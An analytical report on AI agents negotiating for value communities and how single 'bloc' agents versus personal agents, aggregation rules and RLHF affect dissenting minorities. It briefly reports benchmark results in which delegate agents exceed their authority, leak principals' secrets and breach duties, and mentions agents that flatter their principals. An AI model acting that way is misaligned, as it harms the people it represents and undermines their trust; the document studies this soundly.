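# Dissenting minorities within a value community: one AI agent for the whole group or one for each member

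## Two ways to represent a community, and who its dissenters are

A value community is a group of people who share a moral, religious or political outlook and can act as one party in a bargain. Examples include a church and an animal welfare movement with members and funds. Such communities disagree with each other about laws, the use of common resources and what the long-term future should contain, and they settle some of these disagreements by bargaining. AI agents (AI systems that take actions for people, beyond answering questions) could come to do much of that bargaining. A community would then have to choose between sending one agent for everybody and having each member send their own. The choice matters most to dissenters, the members who disagree with the community's majority on the issue being negotiated. The majority's negotiator would represent them if the community sent one agent,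 whereas having their own agents would let them speak for themselves but with much less bargaining power.

### What communities have to trade

People with different moral views can often both gain from a trade, for the same reason that people with different tastes can. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian for the animals' sake and gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to such charities and eats meat, mostly because it is convenient. They agree that she will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty and that he will stop eating meat. Paul accepts a small inconvenience and, as he sees it, sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals for a modest sum. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that differences between the parties' moral views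 make possible. Even people with directly opposed goals can trade this way. In another of Ord's cases, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity. Both would rather have $2,000 go to Oxfam, an aid charity they both approve of, than have their gifts cancel out.

Let d be the default, or disagreement point, which is the state of affairs if the parties make no deal. Let c₁(x) and c₂(x) be how good an option x is on each party's moral view. A deal x is open to them only if c₁(x) > c₁(d) and c₂(x) > c₂(d), since a party that does worse than the default will refuse. Ord calls the distance above the default the moral surplus. Several deals may meet this condition. Which one the parties reach depends on how they negotiate, and they can lose much of the surplus by negotiating badly.

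Ord's parties are single people, and the condition protects each of them because each can refuse. If a community takes Victoria's place, the function c₁ becomes the community's view, which in practice mostly means the view of its majority or its leaders, and a member who disagrees cannot refuse the trade herself. Ord warns that a moral trade guarantees an improvement only on the views of those who make it, and can make things worse on the views of outsiders. A dissenter can be in the outsider's position even though her community is a party to the trade and she contributes part of what it gives up.

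Little trade of this kind happens today. Ord attributes this mostly to the difficulty of establishing trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul is not eating meat (factual trust) and that he would not have given it up anyway (counterfactual trust). The parties also face the ordinary costs of bargaining. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis behind a British public research funder's programme, argues that AI is rapidly lowering the costs of finding a partner, negotiating terms and enforcing them. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents in digital markets, predicts a similar fall.

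Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how such a negotiation could run. An AI delegate reads the background documents and asks its principal, the person it acts for, about anything it is unsure of. It then negotiates with the other side's delegate through a neutral mediator, which can hear private information from both sides without passing it on. The mediator looks for deals that every party would approve of, and the delegates take proposals back to their principals. Forethought concedes that high-stakes use would require a kind of security that does not exist yet, and that nobody has worked out how to make a system serve a person's best interests instead of flattering them. Cheap monitoring would help with factual trust but would do little for counterfactual trust, which depends on what would have happened without the deal.

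### One agent for all, or one each

Forethought briefly mentions that some delegates might represent groups or coalitions. A bloc agent is a delegate of this kind, a single AI agent that negotiates for a whole value community. A personal agent negotiates for only one member and takes its instructions from that member. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, proposed "voting avatars" that would debate and vote for each citizen, and Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines a personal advocate for everyone. Bloc agents and personal agents are both what Zhu et al. (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, call delegates, because they act without asking for approval at each step, unlike an AI that only advises or coaches a human negotiator.

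According to *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), a person who delegates a negotiation hands over authority to bind them, private information and a stake in the outcome. The person also gives the agent a mandate, meaning instructions on what to seek, concede and refuse. Liu's test negotiations use a simple mandate with two thresholds. The agent may accept an offer that reaches the upper threshold without asking, must never accept one below the lower threshold (the reservation value), and must ask the person about anything in between. Only one member has to answer, so a personal agent is comparatively easy to instruct. But it can commit only that member's money, vote and conduct, not anything that belongs to the community.

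Agents do not yet reliably follow even simple mandates. Liu tested 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) in simulated refund disputes, rentals and sales. The models reached the correct outcome without leaking secrets or exceeding their authority in 6 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the model, and 48 percent of the agreements they made breached at least one duty to the principal. Liu switched off the optional reasoning mode in models that have one, so these figures may understate what those models can do.

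A bloc agent needs more information than its members' wishes. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) models a single agent with N principals. Principal i has a utility function Uᵢ, a private context Cᵢ that the other principals may have no right to see, and a level of authority pᵢ. Someone outside the model also sets a weight wᵢ ≥ 0 for each principal. If a dissenter's weight is zero, her wishes don't affect the agent's choice, even when the agent knows exactly what she wants. The model also has a precedence rule: the agent may not satisfy a request from someone of lower authority at the expense of a conflicting request from someone of higher authority. In a community where elders outrank lay members, a lay dissenter would lose every direct conflict with an elder, however many lay members agreed with her.

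The bloc agent also needs a rule for combining the members' wishes into one position, and the wishes themselves don't determine that rule. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three AI models two users' ratings of five options. In some cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the option that left the less satisfied user best off. When the request did not say who should choose between such rules, the models still named a joint choice in 93 to 98 percent of these cases. If a community leaves the rule out of the mandate, its agent will therefore probably apply one that the community did not choose.

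In exchange, the bloc agent can commit far more. It can pledge the resources of all the members, including dissenters, and promise things no single member could deliver, such as ending a public campaign or changing what the community's schools teach. Other parties should be willing to give more for these larger promises. But when the agent needs approval, it has no single person to ask. Approval has to come from a leader, a council or a poll of the members, and dissenters have a different amount of say in each.

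### Four kinds of dissenter

A hypothetical religious community is negotiating with a secular movement. Most of its members want to tighten limits on research with human embryos and keep a public programme for the poor.

Some members oppose the majority and want embryo research to continue or expand. Whatever the agent wins for the majority on this issue is a loss for them. They are at least easy to find, since a show of hands would reveal them.

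Other members agree with the majority on both items but rank them differently, so a poll that asked only whether members were for or against each item would not reveal their dissent. Suppose the majority values the limits on research at 10 and the programme for the poor at 2, while one member has the numbers the other way round. If the agent stops defending the programme in return for the limits, the majority gains 10 − 2 = 8 and this member loses 8, although she favours both. In moral trade, each side concedes what it cares about less, so an agent with the majority's ranking will concede the item she would have kept.

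Some members accept the shared doctrine but interpret it differently. The community's scripture tells believers to protect the helpless, which the majority takes to include embryos and the minority takes to mean the sick, whom the research might cure. This minority will not call themselves dissenters, because they think the majority has the teaching wrong. A mandate that lists outcomes overrules them openly, but one that only tells the agent to follow the community's teaching may be worse, because it leaves the interpretation to the agent. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to distinguish cases in which a user's stated preferences determine an action from cases in which they do not. It warns that a model that confidently aggregates indeterminate preferences produces a consensus that is absent from the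 data. The paper tested models on preferences, not scripture, but there is little reason to expect a disputed text to be easier.

The last group of dissenters has a grievance against the community itself. Examples are a wife whose religious tribunal refuses her a divorce and a gay member whom the community bars from office. Such members may share the majority's views on embryos and the poor, and rank the two issues the same way. Because the danger to them comes from within the community, a deal that gives it more control over its internal affairs can benefit the bloc but threaten them. Political philosophers debate the position of these members, whom they call internal minorities. One person can be a dissenter in several of these ways at once.

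### Four measures of how dissenters fare

The simplest measure is how often a member gets her way, which is the number of matters that turn out as she wanted divided by the number on which she had a preference. This is easy to compute, but it gives trivial and serious matters equal weight.

A member's gain over the disagreement point, uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(d), takes importance into account. Here uᵢ is how good things are by member i's own values, x is the deal and d is the default. This gain is Ord's moral surplus, calculated for a single member. It can be negative for a dissenter while it is positive for her community. It also depends on the default, so the same deal shows a larger gain if one side can credibly threaten to make everybody's default worse.

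A separate question is whether the other parties learn that some members hold a dissenting view, how many hold it and why. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as a good representative of a person if its participation yields the same expected payoffs as the person's own would. The agent need not imitate the person's wording, provided that the difference does not change the result. But under a decision procedure that ignores minority views, an agent that never mentions the dissenter's view scores as well as one that argues for it. Jarrett and colleagues look for the largest gap in payoffs across a class of procedures, which reveals the silent agent's failure only if the class includes a procedure in which the argument would have made a difference.

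Disclosing dissent can also weaken a community's bargaining position. In Liu's benchmark, a careful rule-based agent captured on average 0.70 of the available surplus, but the same agent captured none when one added sentence stated its limit. Liu scripted the counterparty to exploit such disclosures fully, so a typical opponent might not take as much. But an agent that reports that a large share of its members would settle for less reveals similar information, which gives a community a bargaining reason to keep quiet about its dissenters.

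The remaining measure, a member's protection from her own community, compares what the community can do to her before and after the deal. It covers whether she can appeal to an outside court, whether she can refuse an order, and what she loses by leaving (her exit cost). Unlike the gain, it does not depend on what she currently expects or wants, so the gain cannot substitute for it.

The measures can give different results, as a short case shows. Ruth belongs to the religious community above. She wants a public holiday on its feast day, a burial ground and suitable school meals, each worth 1 to her. She also wants embryo research to expand, which is worth 10 to her, while new limits on it would be a loss of 10. With no deal, all four matters stay as they are. A bloc agent might bring back either of two deals. In the holiday deal, the agent presents the members as unanimous. The community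 gets the holiday, the burial ground, the meals and limits on research, and in return supports a housing plan that Ruth neither likes nor dislikes. In the tribunal deal, the agent tells the secular movement that a third of the members favour the research. The movement asks for wider research licences and gives the community a family tribunal without appeal to the civil courts. Ruth has no plans to marry, and the tribunal is worth 0 to her.

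| Measure | Holiday deal | Tribunal deal |
|---|---|---|
| Matters that go Ruth's way | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Gain over the disagreement point | 3 − 10 = −7 | +10 |
| Her view reaches the table | no | yes |
| Protection from her community | unchanged | weaker |

Ruth should prefer the holiday deal if we judge by the count of wins or by her protection, and the tribunal deal if we judge by either of the other two measures. If she marries after all and later wants a divorce, she will have been wrong to put a zero on the tribunal.

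Real bargaining shows a similar split. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play a repeated three-player game in which a majority divides the points. All the players were human, but the experimenters labeled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players labeled as AI were part of fewer final agreements and earned about 18 percent less per round than players labeled as human. Most of the shortfall came from smaller payoffs in agreements that included them, and a gap remained even when all three players agreed. The experiment tested labels, not dissent, but a measure that only recorded who was part of the agreement would have missed most of the loss.

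### The running example

Three communities, A, B and C, have 100 members each. Every member has one unit of bargaining resource, which may be a vote, a sum of money or a promise of support on some other matter, so each community has 100 units. The communities negotiate over a proposal P, and their members divide as follows.

| Community | Members for P | Members against P | Units of resource |
|---|---|---|---|
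| A | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| C | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The dissenters are the 40 opponents of P in A, the 40 opponents in B and the 10 supporters in C. If A sends a bloc agent, that agent holds 100 units, 40 of which come from opponents of P, and its mandate has to specify what happens to those 40 units. If everyone has a personal agent, 300 agents hold one unit each, and an opponent of P in A can look for allies in B and C. The table records only who is for P and who is against it, so all 90 dissenters are people who want the opposite of what their own majority wants. The example would need at least a second proposal to show differences in ranking, and more facts about A, B and C to show disputes over doctrine or mistreatment inside a community.

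## How one agent turns many views into a single position

Community A has to choose the rule that turns its members' wishes into a mandate, because Du's results suggest that its bloc agent will otherwise choose one itself. The candidate rules differ in how much dissenters lose and in how much the agent must know about each member.

### One issue with a scale of answers

Suppose a law can adopt proposal P in part, on a scale from 0 (all of P) to 10 (none of it). In A, 60 members want 0 and 40 want 10. A member's loss is the squared distance between the agent's position and her own, so a gap of 2 causes four times the loss of a gap of 1. If the agent takes position x, each majority member loses x² and each dissenter loses (10 − x)².

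| Rule | What the agent must know about each member | Position | Loss per dissenter | Loss per majority member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Which option she prefers | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Median | Where her ideal falls in the order from low to high | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Mean | Her ideal, on a scale where distances mean something | 4 | 36 | 16 |
| Sum of utilities | Her loss at every position, in units comparable across members | 4 | 36 | 16 |
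| Best outcome for the worst-off | The same as for the sum | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Lottery weighted by support | Her first choice | 0 (60% chance) or 10 (40% chance) | 60 expected | 40 expected |

Averaging is much better for dissenters here than majority rule. It cuts each dissenter's loss from 100 to 36 and raises each majority member's loss by 16, so the community's total loss falls from 4,000 to 2,400. The worst-off rule helps dissenters a little more, at a slightly higher total of 2,500. The lottery is worse than averaging for everyone, by 24 points each, because squaring losses penalizes extreme outcomes heavily and the lottery always picks an extreme. Its advantage is that the agent needs only a first choice from each member.

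The result depends heavily on how loss grows with distance. If members lose one point per step instead, each dissenter loses 6 at the mean and each majority member loses 4, the same as their expected losses under the lottery. The community's total loss at x is then 60x + 40(10 − x) = 400 + 20x, which is smallest at 0. An agent that maximizes the sum of utilities would therefore adopt the majority's position, although the same rule produced a compromise when losses were squared.

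Averaging fails when a halfway outcome is worthless to both sides. Suppose the other communities will pay for one large building in A, and 60 members want a hospital while 40 want a school. Splitting the money would leave two unfinished buildings that nobody can use. Each member loses 0 if her building goes up and 100 otherwise, so everybody now loses 100 under the mean or the midpoint. Maximising the sum of utilities selects the hospital, with a total loss of 4,000. The worst-off rule ranks the options equally, because each leaves somebody with a loss of 100. If the agent may toss a fair coin, the rule selects the coin toss, which gives everyone an expected loss of 50. The weighted lottery still gives dissenters an expected loss of 60 and the majority 40, so it is now much better for dissenters than the mean.

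Many moral disagreements are probably more like the building than the scale. A law that permits half of all embryo experiments may satisfy neither the members who think embryos are persons nor those who think the sick have a right to the research. A lottery avoids such compromises, but on a single matter it leaves dissenters with a 60 percent chance of getting nothing. It works better over a long series of matters of similar importance, where they can expect to win about 40 percent. A's agent could instead split its 100 units between the two positions, but this raises the winner-take-all dilemma, because a community that splits its weight may lose influence to communities that don't.

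Majority voting can also leave the agent with no option that beats all the others when the options don't lie on a scale. A majority may prefer a to b, another b to c, and another c to a, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. The likelihood of a cycle depends on how members disagree. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that cycles become almost certain as the number of people grows, but that can't be true of every kind of disagreement. If members rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle levels off near 9 percent even in a very large group.

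### Two issues of unequal importance

The community now negotiates over two issues, and the majority and the dissenters want opposite things on both. A majority member values winning the first issue at 9 and the second at 1, while a dissenter values them at 1 and 9. If A votes issue by issue, the 60 majority members win both, so each of them gets 10 out of 10 and each dissenter gets 0.

An agent that sums utilities sides with the majority on the first issue, because 60 × 9 = 540 is more than 40 × 1 = 40. It sides with the dissenters on the second, because 40 × 9 = 360 is more than 60 × 1 = 60. Every member gets 9 points in total. Compared with the majority winning both issues, each majority member loses one point and each dissenter gains nine.

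This protection fails when there are too few dissenters. Community C has only 10. With the same stakes, the second issue is a tie, with 10 × 9 = 90 for the dissenters and 90 × 1 = 90 for the majority. If there were one fewer dissenter, they would lose every issue. Under the worst-off rule, they would keep the second issue however few they were. But a single member could then overrule 99 others on any issue that mattered enough to her, which many communities would find unacceptable.

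The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for summing, which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. If a group's preferences satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which are the same wᵢ that somebody has to set in the model of an agent with many principals. In A, dissenters keep the second issue until their weight falls to a sixth of a majority member's (360 ÷ 6 = 60).

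Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive rules that maximize total utility while limiting the harm to any person or group. This seems like a sensible compromise for a bloc agent. In the squared-distance case, limiting each member's loss to 30 moves A's position from 4 to about 4.5 and raises the majority's loss from 16 to about 20. A limit of 25 gives the same position as the worst-off rule, 5, and no position satisfies a lower limit.

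### Finding out how much members care

These rules require a measure of how strongly members feel. The simplest method is to ask each member for a number, but members can exaggerate by writing 1,000. A community can instead give everyone ten points to divide among the issues. The numbers are then comparable only if all members have the same amount at stake overall, which is false if, say, a tribunal threatens one member's marriage and matters little to the rest.

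The agent could also infer how strongly members feel from their choices. People choose more consistently when they care more, so a member's repeated answers to the same comparison would show how strongly she prefers one option to the other. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that enough repeated answers would recover each person's utilities up to a constant, under the standard model of noisy choice. But members are unlikely to tolerate so much repetition, or to keep answering as though the question were new.

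Members can also exaggerate. Suppose that A's 40 dissenters want 7 on the scale, not 10. If everyone is honest, the mean is 2.8. If the dissenters claim to want 10, the mean rises to 4, which is closer to what they want, and the majority can't exaggerate in the other direction because it is already at the end of the scale. The median doesn't have this problem, since dissenters who move from 7 to 10 stay on the same side of it.

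A budget of points doesn't prevent exaggeration either. In the two-issue case, honest dissenters put 360 points on the second issue. If 34 of the 60 majority members put all ten of their points there, the majority wins it with 366 points (34 × 10 + 26 × 1). The other 26 majority members still win the first issue by 234 to 40. The dissenters can add only 40 more points to the second issue, and four more majority members can offset those by moving all their points there too. No member could do this alone, but a community with strong leaders could organize it easily.

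Economists call a procedure strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a procedure is strategyproof exactly when it amounts to giving each person her favorite outcome from a menu that depends only on what the others report. They study two such procedures, issue-by-issue voting and random dictatorship. In issue-by-issue voting, only the direction of each vote counts, so exaggerating is useless. Random dictatorship, also called the weighted lottery, follows the whole view of one member drawn at random.

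Voting by issue and random dictatorship both serve dissenters poorly in the two-issue case. Voting by issue gives them 0 out of 10. Random dictatorship gives them 4 in expectation and the majority 6, whereas summing honest reports would give everyone 9. A community therefore has to decide how far it trusts its members to report honestly. If exaggeration is likely, random dictatorship looks better for dissenters than a sum that the majority can manipulate. If members are mostly honest, ignoring how strongly they feel about each issue loses much of the benefit that a sum would provide. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the outcome. If two issues interact, so that winning one changes the value of the other, the agent also needs a feature for the combination.

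### When majorities contradict each other

A different problem arises when the answer to one question depends on the answers to others. Suppose A's agent must take a position on banning a medical procedure, and everyone in A agrees that a ban is right if and only if the procedure harms someone who can't consent and a ban would stop it. Of the 100 members, 34 believe both claims, 33 believe only the claim about harm, and 33 believe only the claim about effectiveness.

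| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the procedure harm someone who can't consent? | 67 | 33 |
| Would a ban stop it? | 67 | 33 |
| Should there be a ban? | 34 | 66 |

The community holds, by large majorities, that both conditions for a ban are true and that there should be no ban, even though each member's own views are consistent. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* and prove that it is an instance of a general impossibility. No procedure always yields a consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any combination of individually consistent views, treats members equally, and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' views on that proposition.

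Other communities will want to know why A opposes the ban, and a bloc agent's answer would contradict what A's members believe about the reasons. The agent can avoid this by having members vote on the reasons and deriving its position from the results, but then A supports a ban that 66 of its 100 members reject. Or it can have them vote only on the ban, but then it cannot claim that they share a rationale. Dissenters may therefore win or lose depending on which questions are on the ballot, which gives whoever writes the ballot a good deal of power over them.

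The dilemma doesn't arise in every community. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that majority voting stays consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand on one side of those who say no. A community divided only between liberals and conservatives might meet this condition. The 100 members above don't, and communities whose members dispute the meaning of a text in several independent ways probably don't either.

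### What a model learns from members who disagree

A community might skip all of these choices by training its agent on members' judgments. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns the scores that best explain their choices, and further training pushes the AI towards answers with high scores. The scores are normally fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b is e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)), where r is the score. The model uses the same r for everybody.

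When people disagree, fitting one scoring function r to all of them amounts to holding a vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the learned scores rank options in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority benefits slightly, but poorer students may lose their route to college. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) still treats the Borda result as established.

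The Borda count doesn't always hurt dissenters, though. In the two-issue case, the agent chooses among four packages. If members compare every pair, each member effectively gives 3 points to her favourite and 2, 1 and 0 to the others, in order of preference.

| Package | Value to a majority member | Value to a dissenter | Borda points | Points if the third package is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
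| Majority wins both issues | 10 | 0 | 180 | 120 |
| Majority wins the first, dissenters the second | 9 | 9 | 200 | 100 |
| Dissenters win the first, majority the second | 1 | 1 | 100 | – |
| Dissenters win both issues | 0 | 10 | 120 | 80 |

With all four packages, the trained agent picks the trade worth 9 to everyone, although 60 members prefer the clean sweep. But if the third package, which is worse than the trade for every member, never appears in the training comparisons, the sweep beats the trade by 120 to 100 and dissenters get nothing. They also get nothing if 21 majority members falsely claim to prefer the third package to the trade, because the trade then scores 179 points and the sweep 180. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people have this kind of incentive to misreport under the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists a related weakness,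 the rule's sensitivity to near-duplicate options.

The agent's position also depends on how the community collects the comparisons. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, RLHF follows pairwise majorities instead when a single evaluator labels each comparison. In that case, A's agent should choose the sweep. *Differential Voting* (2026) argues that changing the loss function, the formula for the errors that training minimizes, can also change the voting rule, so this technical choice can determine whether dissenters get 9 or 0.

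Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average utilities from comparisons, even unlimited ones, if it doesn't know who made them. Their partial remedy is to learn a spread of scores for each option instead of a single score. In a test on chatbot data, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for comparisons about helpfulness and 77% for comparisons about harmlessness, but only 53% when they mixed the two without labels. A bloc agent could use the same technique to detect that members disagree without learning who the dissenters are.

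Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with different tastes in answers, trained one reward model on both groups' choices, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices correctly. With equal numbers, it was right about 70 percent of the time for the group that would become the minority. This fell to 49 percent when the majority was twice as large and 42 percent when it was ten times as large, while accuracy for the majority stayed near 72 percent. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so the model came to predict the opposite of the minority's choice more often than not. Most of the drop had happened by two to one, which is not far from the 60 to 40 split in A.

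Their alternative sorts people into groups by their choices, learns a reward for each group, and trains the AI for whichever group is currently worst off. In the same pair of groups, the minority preferred this model's answers to the untrained model's 60 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent after ordinary training at a ratio of ten to one. The majority's figure also rose slightly, from 55 to 57.5 percent. The result is encouraging, but both groups could gain because the comparison was with an untrained model. In the squared-distance case, each member of the majority loses 25 points under the worst-off rule. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that averaging disadvantages minority groups, and limits its claim to controlled data.

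Training a separate model for each community doesn't solve the problem, because each community has minorities of its own. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), which builds reward models for particular countries, warns that national averages can obscure internal minorities. Its weighting method also gives less weight to extreme preferences within a minority's data, to keep out harmful content. This is reasonable, but an agent that did the same inside a religious community might also give less weight to the views of the member with the most to lose.

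### How much satisfaction a single policy can lose

Gölz and colleagues studied how far training on comparisons can fall short even on members' average utility. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained model delivers. A distortion of 2 means members get, on average, half the utility they could have had. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person prefers x to y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where a higher β means choices follow utilities more reliably.

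If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)) when there are many options. At β = 5 this is about 2.5. The proof uses a population with a few intense dissenters. In a version with round numbers, 11 of 100 members value option a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 89 value a at 0 and everything else at 0.05. The 11 choose a almost every time, and the 89 choose against it only slightly more often than not because they barely care, so a wins about half of its comparisons. The other options also win about half of theirs, so the data look like coin flips even though a has an average utility of 0.11 and the rest have about 0.045.

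RLHF's guarantee is weaker than the best possible one. At β = 5, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound of about 6.4 on its distortion. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a head-to-head vote, achieves the optimal 2.5. When training has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it usually does, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning's stays the same. Not everyone seems to accept this criticism of RLHF. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a reply whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

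Low distortion gives dissenters little assurance, because it concerns the average. When members lose one point per step, position 0 has the best average outcome, so an agent with a perfect distortion of 1 would give A's dissenters nothing.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal bound to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. On real people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08 under the paper's method and 1.28 under Nash learning. But the method works by giving different people different answers. In the paper's simplest example, half the population values only the first of two responses and half only the second. Any single policy gives people an average value of 0.5, while giving each half its favourite raises the average to 1. A bloc agent can't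 do this when it negotiates one law for everybody, but it could when the matter is divisible, for instance by bargaining for two kinds of school meal. The system also needs to know which groups each member belongs to, which dissenters may not want to reveal. The guarantee is weaker for groups that supply few comparisons.

### Learning in proportion to support

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead require a single policy to give each group a share. If a fraction w of people rank an option first, the policy must choose it with probability at least α × w, where α = 1 is perfect proportionality. RLHF and Nash learning fail this requirement for every α above zero. With two options and a 60 to 40 split, both always choose the majority's option, and they would do the same at 51 to 49.

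The weighted lottery satisfies the requirement perfectly, but no method can reproduce it from pairwise comparisons alone. Suppose half of one community ranks three options a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. In a second community, half ranks them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both communities. Yet half of the first community ranks a first and nobody ranks b first, while in the second community the reverse is true. A community can avoid this problem if it can ask every member for her first choice, which is an argument for holding a ballot before training anything.

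When the data contain only comparisons between options, Kim and colleagues look at how each option does against its strongest rival. If 70 percent of people prefer that rival, at most 30 percent can have the option as their first choice. Their method gives each option a probability in proportion to this upper limit. With two options, each probability equals the share of people who prefer that option, so the one A's dissenters prefer would get 40 percent. With M options, no method can guarantee an α above 2/M. The method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with share w can't raise its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2, so A's dissenters could reach at most 70 percent.

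Proportionality lowers general satisfaction. Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and measured how often a person would prefer the system's pick to a random film. RLHF scored 78 percent with an α of 0, and the proportional method scored 60 percent with an α of 0.49. Some loss is unavoidable, because no rule can guarantee every group a share and also always choose an option that beats all others by majority. When they trained a small language model, α for differences in style rose from 0.38 to 0.50 with almost no loss. On a synthetic test with ten colours, α reached only 0.09 and the win rate fell from 86 to 62 percent.

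None of these experiments involved a negotiation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between social choice and methods such as MaxMin-RLHF and Nash learning as preprint-level work, not settled practice. An agent might also keep several reward functions and let them vote on each position. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) proposes three axioms for choosing a set that represents members proportionally, but the community would still need a voting rule.

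The proportional method is more basically limited because it uses only members' first choices. In the two-issue case, 60 members rank the majority winning both issues first, and 40 rank the dissenters winning both first. A proportional agent would choose between these two outcomes by a weighted draw, which has an expected value of 4 for a dissenter and 6 for a majority member. It would never pick the trade that is worth 9 to every member, because nobody ranks it first.

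## How a bloc's weight is cast against its own dissenters

Once community A has a mandate, its bloc agent must decide where to put the community's 100 units. Under a winner-take-all rule, the agent puts all 100 behind the option that most members prefer. Under a proportional rule, it divides them in proportion to members' support, so 60 units go to one side and 40 to the other. Dissenters do worse under the winner-take-all rule than if the agent ignored them, because the agent adds their 40 units to the side they oppose.

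### The vote on P

Suppose the three communities decide on P by adding up their units, and the side with more units wins.

| Community | Winner-take-all: for P | Winner-take-all: against P | Proportional: for P | Proportional: against P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 130 | 170 |

P passes by 200 to 100 if all three communities act as blocs. If they all divide their units, it fails by 130 to 170, the same result as a head count, since each member has one unit. The 80 opponents of P in A and B therefore lose because of bloc casting. The 10 supporters of P in C benefit from bloc casting, because although their own agent casts their 10 units against P, the other two agents cast the 80 opponents' units for it.

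If dissenters could withhold their units and all 90 did, P would still pass by 120 to 90. An opponent in A would reduce P's lead by one if she withheld her unit and by two if she cast it against P. Bloc casting can also produce much more lopsided results. With 51 supporters in A, 51 in B and none in C, P would pass although 198 of the 300 members opposed it.

### Why communities act as blocs anyway

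In *The winner-take-all dilemma*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) model the choice of rule as a game between groups. A group's vote margin θ is the share of its members who favour a proposal minus the share who oppose it, so A's margin on P is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and C's is −0.8. A rule φ converts this margin into the share of the group's weight cast for the proposal minus the share cast against it. Under the winner-take-all rule, φ(θ) is +1 when θ is positive and −1 when it is negative. Under the proportional rule, φ(θ) = θ. If group i has weight wᵢ, the proposal passes when the sum of wᵢφᵢ(θᵢ) over all groups is positive, and a coin toss settles a tie. For P, the sum is 100 + 100 − 100 = 100 under the winner-take-all rule and 20 + 20 − 80 = −40 under the proportional rule.

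A member gets 1 if the decision goes her way and −1 if it doesn't. The average for her group is θ if the proposal passes and −θ if it fails. Groups choose their rules before they know which proposals will come up, so a group's payoff is the expected value π = E[θd], where d is +1 if the proposal passes and −1 if it fails. The article's working paper version, *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2022), shows that a typical member's chance of getting her way is (1 + π)/2. A payoff of 0 means a 50 percent chance, and a payoff of 0.25 means a 62.5 percent chance.

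Each group does best by voting as a bloc. If most of A supports P, A's average payoff is higher when P passes, even after counting the dissenters' losses. Moving a unit of A's weight from the other side to P can only make P more likely to pass, so A should move all of it. This holds for any size of majority and whatever rules B and C use. Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that if no group has more than half the total weight, the winner-take-all rule is weakly dominant, meaning that it never does worse than another rule and sometimes does better. Their result allows opinions to be correlated across groups in almost any way.

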